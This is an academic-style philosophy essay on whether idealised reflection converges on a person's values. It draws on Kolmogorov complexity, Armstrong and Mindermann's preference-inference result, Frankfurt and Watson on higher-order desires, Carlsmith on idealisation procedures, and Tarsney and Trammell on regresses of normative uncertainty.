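The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, in some fixed programming language where every program marks its own end. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can print it. A moral code that follows from one rule has low complexity, however many cases it covers, while a code made up of unrelated verdicts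 does not. The choice of language changes K by at most a constant, though Armstrong and Mindermann warn that the constant can be arbitrarily large.

Suppose reflection starts from state s, follows the deterministic step f, and terminates at the fixed point e. A short program can then print e. It contains descriptions of s and f, applies f again and again, compares each state with the one before, and prints the state when nothing has changed. Therefore

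K(e) ≤ K(s) + K(f) + c,

where c is the length of the few lines that do the repeating and comparing. The number of steps doesn't appear. Even if reflection takes a trillion years, the endpoint contains no more information than the starting state and the procedure, apart from the constant. If the person stops before reaching a fixed point, the program must also contain the number of steps, which adds only about 20 bits for a million steps.

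Outside input adds information to the process of reflection, and the order in which it arrives is part of that information. Ten books can be read in 3,628,800 different orders, so the order alone can add up to 22 bits, even if everyone reads the same books.

Claude Shannon's theory of information has a matching result for probabilities. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Let V be the correct answer to some moral question, as a realist would understand it, S the person's starting state, and E the state that reflection produces from S without looking at V again. The *data-processing inequality* is then

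I(V; E) ≤ I(V; S).

Reflection can't add information about V beyond what the starting state contains, even if the procedure uses coin tosses, as long as the tosses have nothing to do with V. Suppose a yes-or-no question is equally likely to have either answer, and a person's only evidence is a hunch that is right three times in four. However long she reflects, she can't raise her chance of being right above 75 percent. If she has three independent hunches of that quality, she can follow the majority and be right about 84 percent of the time. Reflection then helps her, but it does so by using evidence that was already in her starting state.

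A subjectivist has no independent V to track, so the bound on K matters more to her. Suppose she is so evenly torn between loyalty and honesty that exchanging the two throughout her state would change nothing. If her procedure treats them alike, every later state will have the same symmetry, and she will never come to prefer one, however long she reflects. For her to prefer one, something must break the symmetry: a procedure that favours one of them, a chance event such as the random draws that settle ties in equilibrium models, or something from outside.

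These sources differ in how much authority they give the result. Ranking values alphabetically would select honesty, but hardly anyone would conclude that the person valued honesty more deeply. Someone who wants a person's idealised attitudes to explain what is valuable for her would prefer the deciding information to come from her starting state.

### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

Choosing by simplicity seems less arbitrary. Scientists prefer simple theories, and a person could likewise adopt the simplest system of values that fits her judgments. Kolmogorov complexity makes this proposal precise but also hard to carry out.

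She can show that one system is simpler than another by writing a shorter program and running it. To prove that a system is the simplest possible, she has to rule out every shorter program. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that this is generally impossible. His result applies to any consistent formal theory that can express basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. For each such theory there is a number L such that the theory can't prove that any particular object has complexity greater than L, even though all but finitely many objects do.

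Suppose the theory could prove, for a very large L, that a particular object has complexity above L. A program could search through all proofs in order, find the first one of this kind, and print the object. The program needs about log₂ L bits to store L, plus a fixed number of instructions for the search, so for a large enough L it is shorter than L bits. It would then print an object that, according to the proof, no program of that length can print.

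Suppose that "fit" means reproducing all of a person's judgments. Then any proof that no program shorter than m bits fits them also proves that the list of judgments has a complexity of almost m. The theory contains no such proof once m is sufficiently far above L. So the person may have found the simplest system but be unable to prove in that theory that it is the simplest. A stronger theory has a higher limit, but it still has one. She can avoid the problem by using a less ambitious measure of simplicity. For example, the agents in Beisbart and colleagues' model count principles from a finite pool, so they can check every alternative.

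Armstrong and Mindermann's result is specifically about preferences, and it casts doubt on simplicity even if simplicity could be measured perfectly. They ask whether a machine could infer what a person wants by watching her. They assume the machine knows her full policy, π, which assigns an action to every situation. They then split the policy into a reward function, R, which represents her values, and a planner, p, which turns values into actions and includes all her biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π.

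Any reward function can account for a person's observed behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. A man who eats cake every evening may love cake and be good at getting what he wants, hate cake and always act against his own preferences, or want nothing and eat from habit. An observer who allows for irrationality can't rule out any of these explanations by watching him longer.

One would expect a preference for simplicity to exclude the strange explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it doesn't, for any programming language in which a few basic operations are cheap to write. Starting from any compatible pair, a short program can work out the policy and build one of three degenerate pairs from it:

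- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the same rewards made negative.

This also works for the simplest compatible pair, so each degenerate pair is at most a small constant more complex than the simplest. They also prove that reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour the same and barely changes the complexity. If "he loves cake and always acts to get what he wants" is simple, so is "he hates cake and always acts against what he wants", and both predict that he will eat cake.

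Their further claim, that a sensible account of a person is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, is only a conjecture. They support it by pointing to how much detail is needed to describe human biases and how judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals, and within one person over time. But the reversal alone shows that we can't use simplicity to tell a set of values from its opposite.

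The result assumes that the observer sees only behaviour. A reflecting person's state contains more, including her memories and perhaps a feeling of wanting the cake. This extra information could exclude the man who wants nothing, but only if we assume that such feelings indicate values. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them. They argue that people often agree about what others want because they share these assumptions. In a model of reflection, the assumptions would belong to the starting state or the procedure, where the bound on K requires the deciding information to be.

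### Little information, many steps

The bound on K limits how much the endpoint can contain, but not how many steps it takes to reach. Suppose part of a person's state is a counter with 300 binary digits that starts at zero. Each step adds one, and reflection ends when every digit is 1. A few lines describe the whole process, but it takes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps.

A short program can produce that counter's final reading without running the counter, by immediately printing 300 ones. Charles Bennett introduced *logical depth* to identify objects that have no such shortcut. An object's depth is roughly the time its shortest program takes to print it. Strictly, it is the shortest running time of any program that is nearly as short, because a slightly longer program may be much faster. A table of the best move in every chess position is probably deep. The rules of chess are short, so a short program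 could compute the table by working backwards from every finished game, but nobody knows a quick way to do it.

Bennett also proved that a fast and simple process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. If a person's starting state were shallow and her idealised values deep, no clever method could get her there quickly. A faster thinker would take less time but would still have to do the work. Human minds may already be deep, since they evolved over a very long time, and in that case the theorem would not rule out a quick route. The theorem also has little bearing on single verdicts, because a program can print "yes" or "no" at once, and the hard part is finding out which it should print.

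Reflection can also take forever even when the answer is simple. Suppose a person is working out how much weight to give the interests of future people compared with those of people alive now, and her procedure converges on exactly one third. At first she knows only that the weight is between 0 and 1. At each step she divides the remaining interval into four equal parts and keeps the one that contains the weight. Choosing one of four parts takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so each step gives her two more binary digits of the weight and divides her largest possible error by four.

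| Steps taken | The weight lies between | Width of the interval | Bits so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 and 2/4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5/16 and 6/16 | 1/16 | 4 |
| 3 | 21/64 and 22/64 | 1/64 | 6 |
| 10 | 349,525/1,048,576 and 349,526/1,048,576 | 1/1,048,576 | 20 |

After five steps she can give the weight to the nearest percentage point, and after ten she knows it to within one part in a million. She can reach any finite precision this way, but the interval never shrinks to a single number. To get the exact value, she would have to examine the procedure itself and work out that it leads to one third.

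The two bits per step don't violate the bound on K. In binary, one third is 0.010101…, so a very short program can print any number of its digits. The digits are new to her, but her starting state and procedure had already determined them. If a weight's digits followed no pattern, however, no finite starting state and procedure could determine all of them, and beyond some point they would have to come from chance or from outside.

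Whether she needs the exact weight depends on the decision she faces. If a policy is worth its cost whenever the weight is above 0.3, she can approve it after two steps, because the whole interval is then above 0.3 and further steps can't change the decision. If the policy breaks even at exactly one third, the interval will contain one third after every step, so she will never learn by narrowing it whether the weight is above, below or equal to one third.

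## Reflecting on the standards of reflection

The person who narrows down the weight of future people's interests never asks whether her procedure is a good way to choose that weight. The trolley agent likewise assumes that faithfulness to her old judgments deserves a weight of 0.10. Real people do question such assumptions. Someone may decide that she has been too attached to her first reactions, or too fond of neat theories, and change how she reasons as well as what she concludes.

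If a person can revise her standards, the rising-score argument no longer guarantees that her reflection will end, because it needs a single score by which every change is an improvement. Suppose she values simplicity and removes the exceptions from her moral code. Living by the simpler code, she learns to pay attention to particular cases, so she restores the exceptions. She then finds the code too complicated and comes to value simplicity again. Each change is an improvement by the standard she holds when she makes it, but she will go back and forth forever unless she learns from the earlier rounds.

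She might look for a higher standard to judge between the two. Philosophers who study free will have argued for decades about whether a search for ever higher standards can end.

### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt's essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) begins with the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may have a first-order desire for a cigarette and a second-order desire not to want it. Frankfurt was most interested in what he called second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move her to act. An addict who hates his craving has such a volition, and through it he sides with one of his desires against another. A "wanton" addict may feel the same conflict but doesn't care which desire he acts on.

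Gary Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that a second-order desire is just one more desire, and adding it to a conflict gives none of the desires authority over the rest. Someone who can be indifferent to which of her first-order desires wins can be just as indifferent about her second-order desires, and the same question arises at the third and fourth orders. Watson preferred to start from what a person values, meaning the principles and ends she would defend when calm and not deceiving herself.

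In *Frankfurt's Account of Freedom*, Holton gives two examples that support Watson's doubts. Someone might want to want strawberries because a taste for them would be socially useful, but nobody would look to this second-order desire for her deepest values. A hypnotist could also implant a second-order desire in someone, who then brings her other desires into line with it. Her will would then fit Frankfurt's description of a free will. Requiring a third-order desire that approves of the implanted one doesn't help, because the hypnotist could implant that too.

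Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971. He granted that only common sense and fatigue keep people from forming desires of ever higher orders, but he thought a person could end the series without cutting it off arbitrarily. If she commits herself decisively to acting on her desire to concentrate on her work, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and she does not need to ask whether she wants to want this. Watson answered that such a commitment merely amounts to a refusal to continue the series.

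As Peeters (2016) recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt conceded in 1988 that his talk of decisive commitment had been obscure, and compared such commitment to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures can always add it up again, but she has a reason to stop when her results agree and she expects further checks to agree too. In 1992 he described a satisfied person as one whose whole mind shows an "absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition", which is close to the definition of a fixed point.

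The comparison with arithmetic is less helpful for someone whose desires conflict. Holton notes that she has to decide in favour of one of them, and that Frankfurt doesn't explain this decision in terms of desires. Repeated checks also miss some errors, since a person who believes that seven eights are 54 will get the same wrong total every time she adds up the column. Someone else could point out the correct total to her, but a subjectivist has no such independent answer to check against.

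Satisfaction seems too easy to achieve, since the hypnotist's victim may be perfectly satisfied. Peeters considers it too weak even as a criterion for being a person. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* defends Frankfurt, arguing that critics who find no normative foundations in his work often miss its aim, which is to explain how people can avoid being passive about what they care about. That defence may be fair, but a theory of idealised values also has to explain why a person should accept the values she would be satisfied with.

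In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, David Lewis (2009) identifies a person's values with what she would desire to desire under ideal conditions. His definition stops at second-order desires, so she needs no third-order desire to certify them. But Lewis himself notes that the definition raises the question of which conditions are ideal. He answers that they are conditions of full imaginative acquaintance, yet someone who knows this can still ask why those conditions, and not others, should determine what she values.

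### Three ways to choose a procedure

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith asks what could make one idealisation procedure the right one. The question would be easy to answer for Clippy, an imaginary robot whose goal of making paperclips is a line in its program. Engineers could improve Clippy's knowledge and intelligence and check that the line hadn't changed. Carlsmith assumes that people's values aren't stored in one place like this. So a subjectivist can't test a procedure by whether it preserves a person's true values, because on her view those are whatever the right procedure yields.

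A theorist could try to choose the procedure without consulting the person's attitudes. Carlsmith thinks full information is the most promising candidate, because someone who has it has nothing left to learn from the world. But it leaves conflicts among her values unresolved, so the theorist has to add rules for resolving them, such as how much weight to give simple principles against intuitions about cases. Carlsmith isn't persuaded that the theorist can borrow rules that work in science, where people can check the results. Simplicity may be a good guide in physics because the truth there is often simple, but that gives no reason to prefer simple values if there is no independent truth about values. Other theorists would have many copies of the person argue, trade and vote, but somebody must then write the voting rules, and opinions about which rules are best depend on values. Even Watson's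 cool moment assumes that people judge better when they are cool.

The procedure could instead depend on the person's actual attitudes, so that she should reflect calmly, for example, because she trusts calm reflection. This fits the spirit of subjectivism, but she may be as divided about procedures as about everything else. Telling her to settle this by the best procedure is like telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to vote under the best one. Her choice might also depend on arbitrary factors, such as the weather or what she ate for breakfast.

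Watson's objection also applies here. Carlsmith describes a woman named Harriet who wants a co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't want this. Most of us hope the wish will prevail, but it is also a desire, and it isn't obvious why attitudes about attitudes should overrule the rest. If a person's present preferences determine which reflection procedure she should use, she can't be mistaken about the choice, yet people think they can be. Someone who learns that her favourite method of reflection would make her lose a value she cherishes may well reject the method and keep the value. Others would choose a method that locks in their beliefs before they have learned much, and it is natural to object that they wouldn't choose it if they knew more.

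That objection appeals to the person's idealised attitudes, and Carlsmith considers letting these choose the procedure, so that the right procedure is the one the person would choose after idealisation. But her choice may depend on which procedure is used to idealise her. If that is again the one she would choose after idealisation, the definition is circular and doesn't select any procedure.

### Why self-ratification is too easy

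This circularity might still provide a test. A procedure is self-ratifying if the person who has gone through it endorses it, and we could require the right procedure to be self-ratifying.

Carlsmith imagines a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips, and she meets this requirement. By her present values the procedure was excellent, because it turned someone with other concerns into a devoted maker of paperclips. Someone brainwashed into caring only about bricks would approve of her own procedure on the same grounds, and each would think the other's had been a disaster. There could be as many self-ratifying procedures as there are values that a procedure can instil.

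A few cases of brainwashing would fail the test. If a manipulator instilled a horror of manipulation in his victim, she would condemn what he had done as soon as she found out. But honest reflection can fail too. After years of careful thought, someone might conclude that people should follow tradition instead of working out their values for themselves. She would then disapprove of how she had reached that conclusion, while the paperclip maker would have no such misgivings. The test ignores what the person cared about beforehand, which is where most people would look for a difference between the two.

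### The regress of checking

A compromise would be to start from the person's actual attitudes and add checks to catch her mistakes. Carlsmith tried to build such a procedure and found no natural place to stop.

Suppose a person concludes that distance makes no moral difference. She could be wrong, so she decides to accept the conclusion only if several copies of her think it over and approve. Any step in their deliberation could also be a mistake, so she asks further copies to approve those steps, but these copies can make mistakes too. If she declares that a particular level of copies needs no checking, she can still wonder whether she would trust that level if she thought about it for longer.

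The work grows quickly. If her argument has ten steps, and checking any step takes another ten, then one level of checks adds 100 steps, and three levels add 11,100. She still gets an answer as long as there is a last level. Without one, she can never accept even the first step, because every check has to wait for further checks. Carlsmith pictures an army of his own copies who can't move until all their supervisors have arrived, and there are always more supervisors to come.

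Limiting the checks seems arbitrary. Carlsmith imagines someone telling him that his values are whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, as long as they take no step that another ten copies wouldn't endorse after considering it for a thousand years. He wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or more levels of checking. He compares this to a game of naming the largest number, in which a player can beat any number by adding one.

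The problem arises only from how subjectivists use the procedure. Someone who only wants good advice could simply consult the ten copies. A realist could say that each extra level makes an error less likely, and stop when the remaining risk is small. But a subjectivist who chooses a particular procedure can't call its results slightly inaccurate, because on her view they are correct by definition, even if a longer procedure would have given different ones.

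Verdicts could stop changing even if there is no limit to how many levels of checks a procedure can have. For example, every procedure with more than four levels might yield the verdict that a particular betrayal was wrong. There would then be no best procedure, but the question of whether the betrayal was wrong would still have a definite answer. Whether verdicts settle depends on how much each additional level can change them.

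### Ending too early

Stuart Armstrong's *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* is about the opposite danger, that reflection ends too early. Armstrong was mainly concerned with AI systems that change their own goals or design their successors, but he thought reflective equilibrium had the same weakness.

The usual sign that a person has finished reflecting is that she has no urge to change her outlook. Armstrong calls this criterion self-referential, because she judges her outlook by standards that belong to it. The process starts from her original values, but they play no part in the test that ends it. If something goes wrong along the way, she may still arrive at an outlook that passes the test, so passing shows only that the outlook is stable. Armstrong remarks that some moral realists might welcome an endpoint that doesn't depend on where a person started. They could do so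 only if there were one endpoint or a small group of them, and he expects many.

Errors tend to cause this kind of false convergence, because a mistake that leads to a stable outlook becomes permanent. Suppose each step carries an independent 1 percent chance of losing some value for good. The chance that she has lost at least one is 63 percent after 100 steps and 95 percent after 300. More checking helps only if it prevents more errors than it introduces. If checks halved the risk per step but turned 100 steps into 200, her chance of losing at least one value would still be about 63 percent.

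An example shows how a careless procedure can reach a fixed point sooner than a careful one. It builds on Armstrong's conflict between preserving cultures and respecting individual freedom. A woman holds two principles, and a rule about how to revise them:

- **Custom:** A community may require its members to keep its customs.
- **Freedom:** Adults may live as they choose.
- **Patience:** Never give up a principle just to save work.

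The woman's principles imply opposite answers to four questions: whether a village may forbid its members to sell their houses to outsiders, whether a religious order may expel a monk who marries, whether elders may choose a young woman's husband, and whether a town may fine people who work on its holy day. She will stop reflecting when her principles no longer conflict on any of these and her outlook breaks none of the rules she still holds.

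| Step | Careful procedure | Careless procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The village may forbid sales, because its customs would otherwise die out. | She gives up Custom. |
| 2 | The order may expel the monk, because he can live elsewhere. | She notices that this broke Patience, and gives up Patience. |
| 3 | The elders may not choose the husband, even if the custom dies out. | No change |
| 4 | This undermines her reason in step 1, so the village may now only ask to buy first. | |
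| 5 | The town may not fine people, but may exclude them from its feast. | |
| 6 | No change | |

The careful procedure reaches a fixed point in five steps, and the woman keeps both principles, with limits on each. The careless procedure reaches one in two steps, and she keeps only Freedom. Both endpoints pass the same test. She broke a rule in the careless version, but she no longer holds that rule when she applies the test.

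Armstrong suggests that people could try to make fewer errors, work out more of the right answer in advance, stay close to where they started, or find out what bad endpoints have in common and avoid them. The faithfulness measure in Beisbart and colleagues' model partly keeps an agent close to her starting point. A commenter on Armstrong's essay proposed that resolving an inconsistency should never make a person's morality less complex, which would have prevented the woman from simply dropping Custom. Another commenter objected that someone with different codes of conduct for people of different races could make her morality more consistent by treating everyone alike, but that this would also make it less complex.

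These safeguards are themselves standards. If a person can revise them, she can lose them the way the woman lost Patience. If she can't, some of her standards are beyond criticism, which was the objection to letting her actual attitudes choose the procedure.

### When a doubt requires a check

The fact that any step could be mistaken doesn't mean that someone must check every step, so the regress of checking relies on a questionable inference. A person might need to check a step only when she has some reason to doubt it, and that reason has to come from standards she still accepts. Watson argued similarly about values that someone can reject some of her ends only from the standpoint of others she keeps. She can question any one of her standards, but not all of them at once. On this view, the person adding up figures can reasonably stop when she has no reason to expect a different total.

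This defence works only if people's doubts are a good guide to their mistakes. At her endpoint, the careless woman has no reason for doubt, because she has dropped the rule that would have given her one. The hypnotist's victim may be in the same position.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests, as a precaution, taking small steps and letting each version of the person approve the next. An altruist would not approve of being brainwashed into caring only about paperclips, however pleased she would be afterwards. Carlsmith agrees that it would be reasonable to defer to such a process. But the commenter expects it to help mainly with the most obvious and urgent problems, leaving the hard questions about which idealisation is best.

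Small steps can also add up to a change that the person would have rejected at the start. A comment on *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* describes someone who keeps improving her life a little, with more fame or better company, and eventually notices that she would prefer her original life. She could guard against this by comparing each new state with her original one as well as the previous one, but this would also rule out any improvement she could appreciate only after making it.

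The choice of procedure would matter less if many procedures led to the same values. Carlsmith considers the hope that more time, copies and checks would eventually stop changing the conclusion, and that many different procedures would roughly agree on it. He gives no evidence for this, and it is hard to see how anyone could collect much. The trolley agent is a small example of disagreement, since her final view about the bystander depended on how much weight she gave to simplicity.

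If procedures disagree, a subjectivist can accept that some questions of value have no answer and still reject some procedures outright. Carlsmith notes that people who can't agree on a voting system may all oppose one under which everyone loses horribly. He also suggests that a person's possible idealised selves might disagree about a great deal, yet each might create a better world, from her point of view, than she would create without further reflection. She could then reasonably defer to any of them, though Carlsmith thinks the choice is hers. The woman with the two principles is in a similar position before she starts. She may not know which of several careful procedures is best, but as long as she holds Patience, she has a reason to reject the careless one.

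## Uncertainty at every level: convergence without a last step

The woman with the two principles can give each of the careful procedures a probability and look for a choice that does reasonably well across all of them, so she doesn't have to rely on just one. Her doubt about which is best is *normative uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty about which moral or decision theory is correct, rather than about facts. To act on it, she needs a way to weigh the theories against one another, and she may be unsure about that too.

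### How the regress begins

Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, describes Martha, who is choosing between steak and tofu for dinner. She prefers steak and has concluded from her reading that eating it isn't wrong, but she isn't completely certain. Suppose she puts the chance that it is gravely wrong at 5 percent. Suppose also that tofu is worth 0, while steak is worth 1 if it is permissible and −100 if it isn't.

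Philosophers have proposed several rules for such cases. Under My Favourite Theory, Martha follows the moral theory she thinks most probable, so she orders the steak. Another rule is to maximise *expected choiceworthiness*, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. She multiplies the value of steak on each moral view by the probability of that view and adds the results, which gives 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05. By this rule she should have the tofu. If she doesn't know which rule is right, she needs a further rule for choosing between them, and she may doubt that one as well.

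In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney explains how this could leave Martha with nothing she can rationally choose. His argument starts from the assumption that norms apply only to people who believe them, a view he calls internalism. As long as Martha gives some credence to a norm that forbids steak, she can't act on a rival norm that permits it unless a higher norm allows her to go ahead despite her doubt. But reasonable people have at least a little doubt about norms at every level, so she will face the same problem at each higher level. More time to think wouldn't help, because the argument applies even to an agent who can do any calculation instantly. Tarsney concludes that internalism is false, since such an agent must sometimes be able to choose rationally.

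Andrew Sepielli was more hopeful, suggesting that each time a person steps back to a higher level, some of her options might drop out for good. Tarsney (2019), in an early draft of *Metanormative Regress*, points out that if Martha has finitely many options, the list must eventually stop shrinking, but it may stop with several left. If she gives some credence at every level to a norm that permits steak and to another that permits tofu, she will never eliminate either option.

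Sepielli also noticed that the regress doesn't bother him in everyday life. In *Should you look before you leap*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, he distinguishes a conscious feeling of having no direction from the milder doubt he has about any claim he wouldn't bet his life on. He has only the milder doubt about a guitar's strings, so he can play a chord without thinking, but on a banjo he has to try. As Tarsney notes, Sepielli grants that this explains only how people manage to act, not whether they are being reckless. Sepielli concludes only that a leap of faith about a higher rule is better than one about an ordinary moral rule.

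### Refusing to take the first step

Weatherson avoids the regress by denying that Martha's moral doubts should affect what she does. She may eat the steak if eating meat is permissible, despite her 5 percent doubt, but if it is wrong, her confidence does not excuse her. He also does not excuse a father in the 1950s who sincerely believed he should save for his son's education and not his daughter's. On this view, there is no correct rule for handling moral uncertainty, so nobody needs a further rule for choosing one.

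Weatherson treats doubts about facts differently. He agrees that Carla, who is baking a cake, mustn't use a bottle that almost certainly contains sweetener but might contain arsenic. But he thinks Martha is less like Carla than like Bob, who knows that art leaves him cold but can't rule out a colleague's argument that appreciating beauty is part of a good life. Weatherson thinks it is perfectly rational for Bob to skip the gallery. To have a reason to go, Bob would need to care about his welfare "whatever that turns out to be", and not just about the health, happiness and friendship that it actually consists of. Similarly, Martha's reason for turning down the steak would have to be concern for morality as such and not for the cow. Weatherson, following Michael Smith, regards that motive as a kind of fetish.

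He also has a logical objection to the simplest rule for moral risks, that it is wrong to do what might be wrong when another option is certainly permissible. If Martha accepted this rule and was aware of her own doubts, the slightest doubt about eating steak would make her certain that it was wrong. She could never be unsure about it, which is absurd for such a hard question. The objection doesn't apply to every rule. A person who maximises expected choiceworthiness can remain unsure whether eating steak is wrong and still have a reason to avoid it.

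Tarsney finds a case by the philosopher Podgorski all but decisive against Weatherson's position. A person is equally unsure between two moral theories and can choose a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. On the first theory, outcome one is worth 1 and outcome two is worth −2. On the second, these values are reversed. The gamble has an expected value of −0.5 on either theory, so if her moral beliefs are irrelevant, she must take the safe option. But she also knows that outcome one will occur if the first theory is true, and outcome two if the second is, so the gamble is certain to be worth 1. She can see this only by considering her moral and factual beliefs together.

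### One norm that applies whatever a person believes

Tarsney's own solution lets Martha's moral doubts count but stops at the first rule for handling them. According to the *enkratic principle*, a rational person responds appropriately to her beliefs about what she has reason to do. Tarsney uses maximising expected choiceworthiness as a working version of this principle. Tarsney holds that it applies to Martha even if she doubts or rejects it, so she should have the tofu and needs no third rule.

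Tarsney defends holding Martha to a rule she doesn't accept on the grounds that every general theory of rationality applies to some people who reject it. To avoid this, a theory would have to say that people can't be wrong about what is rational for them, and then it is unclear what their beliefs about rationality would be about. He adds that the principle concerns Martha's beliefs about the reasons for and against steak. If she believes that ordering steak is rational because My Favourite Theory permits it, that belief doesn't identify anything good about steak. Tarsney's 2019 draft concedes that, on this view, norms of rationality can't help people with their doubts about rationality itself.

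The draft also describes how the regress could return. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, Martha has to compare the values that different moral theories assign to an act, and she may not know how. Perhaps eating meat, if wrong, is worth −10 on her scale rather than −100. The expected value of steak would then be 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, and she should order it. In the later version, Tarsney proposes treating the two figures as belonging to different moral theories. If Martha divides her 5 percent equally between them, steak is worth 0.95 − 2.5 − 0.25 = −1.8, and she should have the tofu. Her doubt about the comparison is now a doubt about morality, which the principle already covers.

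This ends the regress at the second level, but it doesn't show that higher levels would have agreed. If they did agree, a person might be able to use all of them without relying on a norm she disbelieves.

### Ranges that shrink to a point

Tarsney considers Philip Trammell's 2021 work the most promising argument that the levels agree. In Trammell's framework, a person chooses among finitely many acts and doesn't know exactly what each is worth, because she is unsure about the facts. A decision theory takes an act's possible values, with their probabilities, and returns a single value. If she knew which decision theory was correct, the value it returned would be the act's value for her. If she is unsure, her theories return several values, and she can apply the same theories to those values, going up one level each time. In the model of reflection, her state is a list of values from all her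 theories, and each reflection step produces the next list.

Trammell's first theorem guarantees that each act has exactly one value that lies within the range of claims at every level, provided that six conditions hold:

- **Finitely many theories:** She gives positive probability to only finitely many decision theories.
- **Completeness:** Each theory returns a value for every act, whatever the possible values and their probabilities.
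- **Continuity:** If the values that go into a theory change slightly, the values that come out also change only slightly.
- **Cardinal values:** Differences between values are meaningful, as they are for temperatures, and all the theories use the same scale.
- **The Dominance Principle:** If every claim about an act at some level is at least x, and one is higher than x, then the act is worth more than x. If every claim is at most x, and one is lower, then it is worth less than x.
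- **The Analog Principle:** The same decision theory is correct at every level, so she can use the same list of theories, with the same probabilities, each time.

The Dominance Principle makes the range shrink. Whenever her theories disagree about an act's value, that value must lie strictly between the lowest and highest values they assign. She therefore gives no credence to a higher-level theory that assigns either extreme, and the next range lies strictly inside the last one. At successive levels, the lowest value rises and the highest falls, so each approaches a limit.

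But a range can shrink forever without shrinking to a point. If successive levels remove a quarter of it, then a ninth of the remainder, then a sixteenth, and so on, the widths are 3/4, 2/3, 5/8 and 3/5 of the original, and they never fall below one half. The Analog Principle rules this out by preventing her from using theories that make ever smaller adjustments as she goes up. Continuity rules out a single theory whose adjustments keep getting smaller as the range approaches some positive width. Suppose she has two theories whose claims approach 0.2 and 0.6. If the claims were exactly 0.2 and 0.6, the theories would raise the lower one, say to 0.25. By continuity, they must also raise it to almost 0.25 when the claims are very close to 0.2 and 0.6. The lowest claim would then exceed 0.2, although it was supposed to approach 0.2 without ever exceeding it.

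### An act worth one third

Trammell illustrates the theorem with an act that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. A person divides her credence equally between a neutral theory, under which an act is worth its expected value, and a cautious theory, under which it is worth the average of its expected value and its lowest possible value.

At the first level, the neutral theory gives the act a value of 1/2. The cautious theory gives it 1/4, the average of 1/2 and 0. The person now has two possible values for the act, each with probability 1/2, and applies both theories to them. The neutral theory gives their average, 3/8. The cautious theory gives 5/16, the average of 3/8 and the lower value, 1/4.

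If x is the neutral claim and y the lower, cautious claim at some level, the claims at the next level are

x′ = (x + y)/2 and y′ = x/4 + 3y/4.

| Level | Neutral claim | Cautious claim | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 5/16 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 11/32 | 21/64 | 1/64 |
| 4 | 43/128 | 85/256 | 1/256 |

Subtracting the second formula from the first gives x′ − y′ = (x − y)/4, so the gap at level k is 4⁻ᵏ. After ten levels it is less than one millionth. It never reaches zero, so this person's reflection converges in the limit but doesn't terminate.

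She can find the limit without climbing. Adding the first formula to twice the second gives x′ + 2y′ = x + 2y, so this sum never changes. It equals 1 at the first level, and since the two claims approach the same number, three times that number must also be 1. The act is therefore worth 1/3. (Trammell claims that a finite proof always finds the limit, which is a question for computability theory.)

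How many levels the person has to go through depends on the decision she faces, as with the weight of future people's interests. If the other act is certainly worth 0.3, her theories agree from the second level on, but if it is certainly worth 0.33, she has to go to the fourth level for them to agree.

If the alternative is worth exactly 1/3, the theories never agree, because the neutral claim is above 1/3 at every finite level and the cautious claim is below it. The acts turn out equally good only in the limit. Sepielli's hope fails here because neither act is ever eliminated. Tarsney considers a stronger hypothesis, that all the theories would permit the same acts from some level on, and it fails too. Even so, the question of which act is better has a definite answer.

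### Stubborn theories

Trammell calls theories that respect the Dominance Principle "compromising" and those that don't "stubborn". One stubborn theory is the worst-case rule, under which an act is worth its lowest possible value. A small credence in a theory like this can determine the result.

Suppose a gamble has a 99 percent chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0, while the alternative is certainly worth 0.0001. At every level, a person has 99 percent credence in expected value and 1 percent in the worst-case rule. At the first level, the gamble is worth 0.99 by expected value and 0 by the worst-case rule. At the second, weighting those two values by the person's credences gives an expected value of 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0, or 0.9801. At level k the expected value is 0.99ᵏ, and the worst-case value is still 0.

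For hundreds of levels, the theory she considers 99 percent likely strongly favours the gamble. It still narrowly favours the gamble at level 916, where the gamble's value is 0.99⁹¹⁶, or about 0.0001004. At level 917 that value falls to about 0.000099, and both theories favour the alternative. In the limit, the gamble's value is 0. Trammell finds it deeply counterintuitive that the agent should prefer 0.0001 to a 99 percent chance of 1. Reducing her credence in the worst-case rule to one in a million would only delay the reversal to about level 9.2 million.

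Someone who checked only her favourite theory's verdict would have seen the same answer 916 times in a row and could easily have mistaken it for an endpoint. The range of each act's possible values is a better guide. Until level 917, the gamble's range runs from 0 to more than 0.0001, so it includes the alternative's value and the comparison is still undecided. Once the ranges of two acts no longer overlap, their ranking can't change, provided that the values stay within those ranges.

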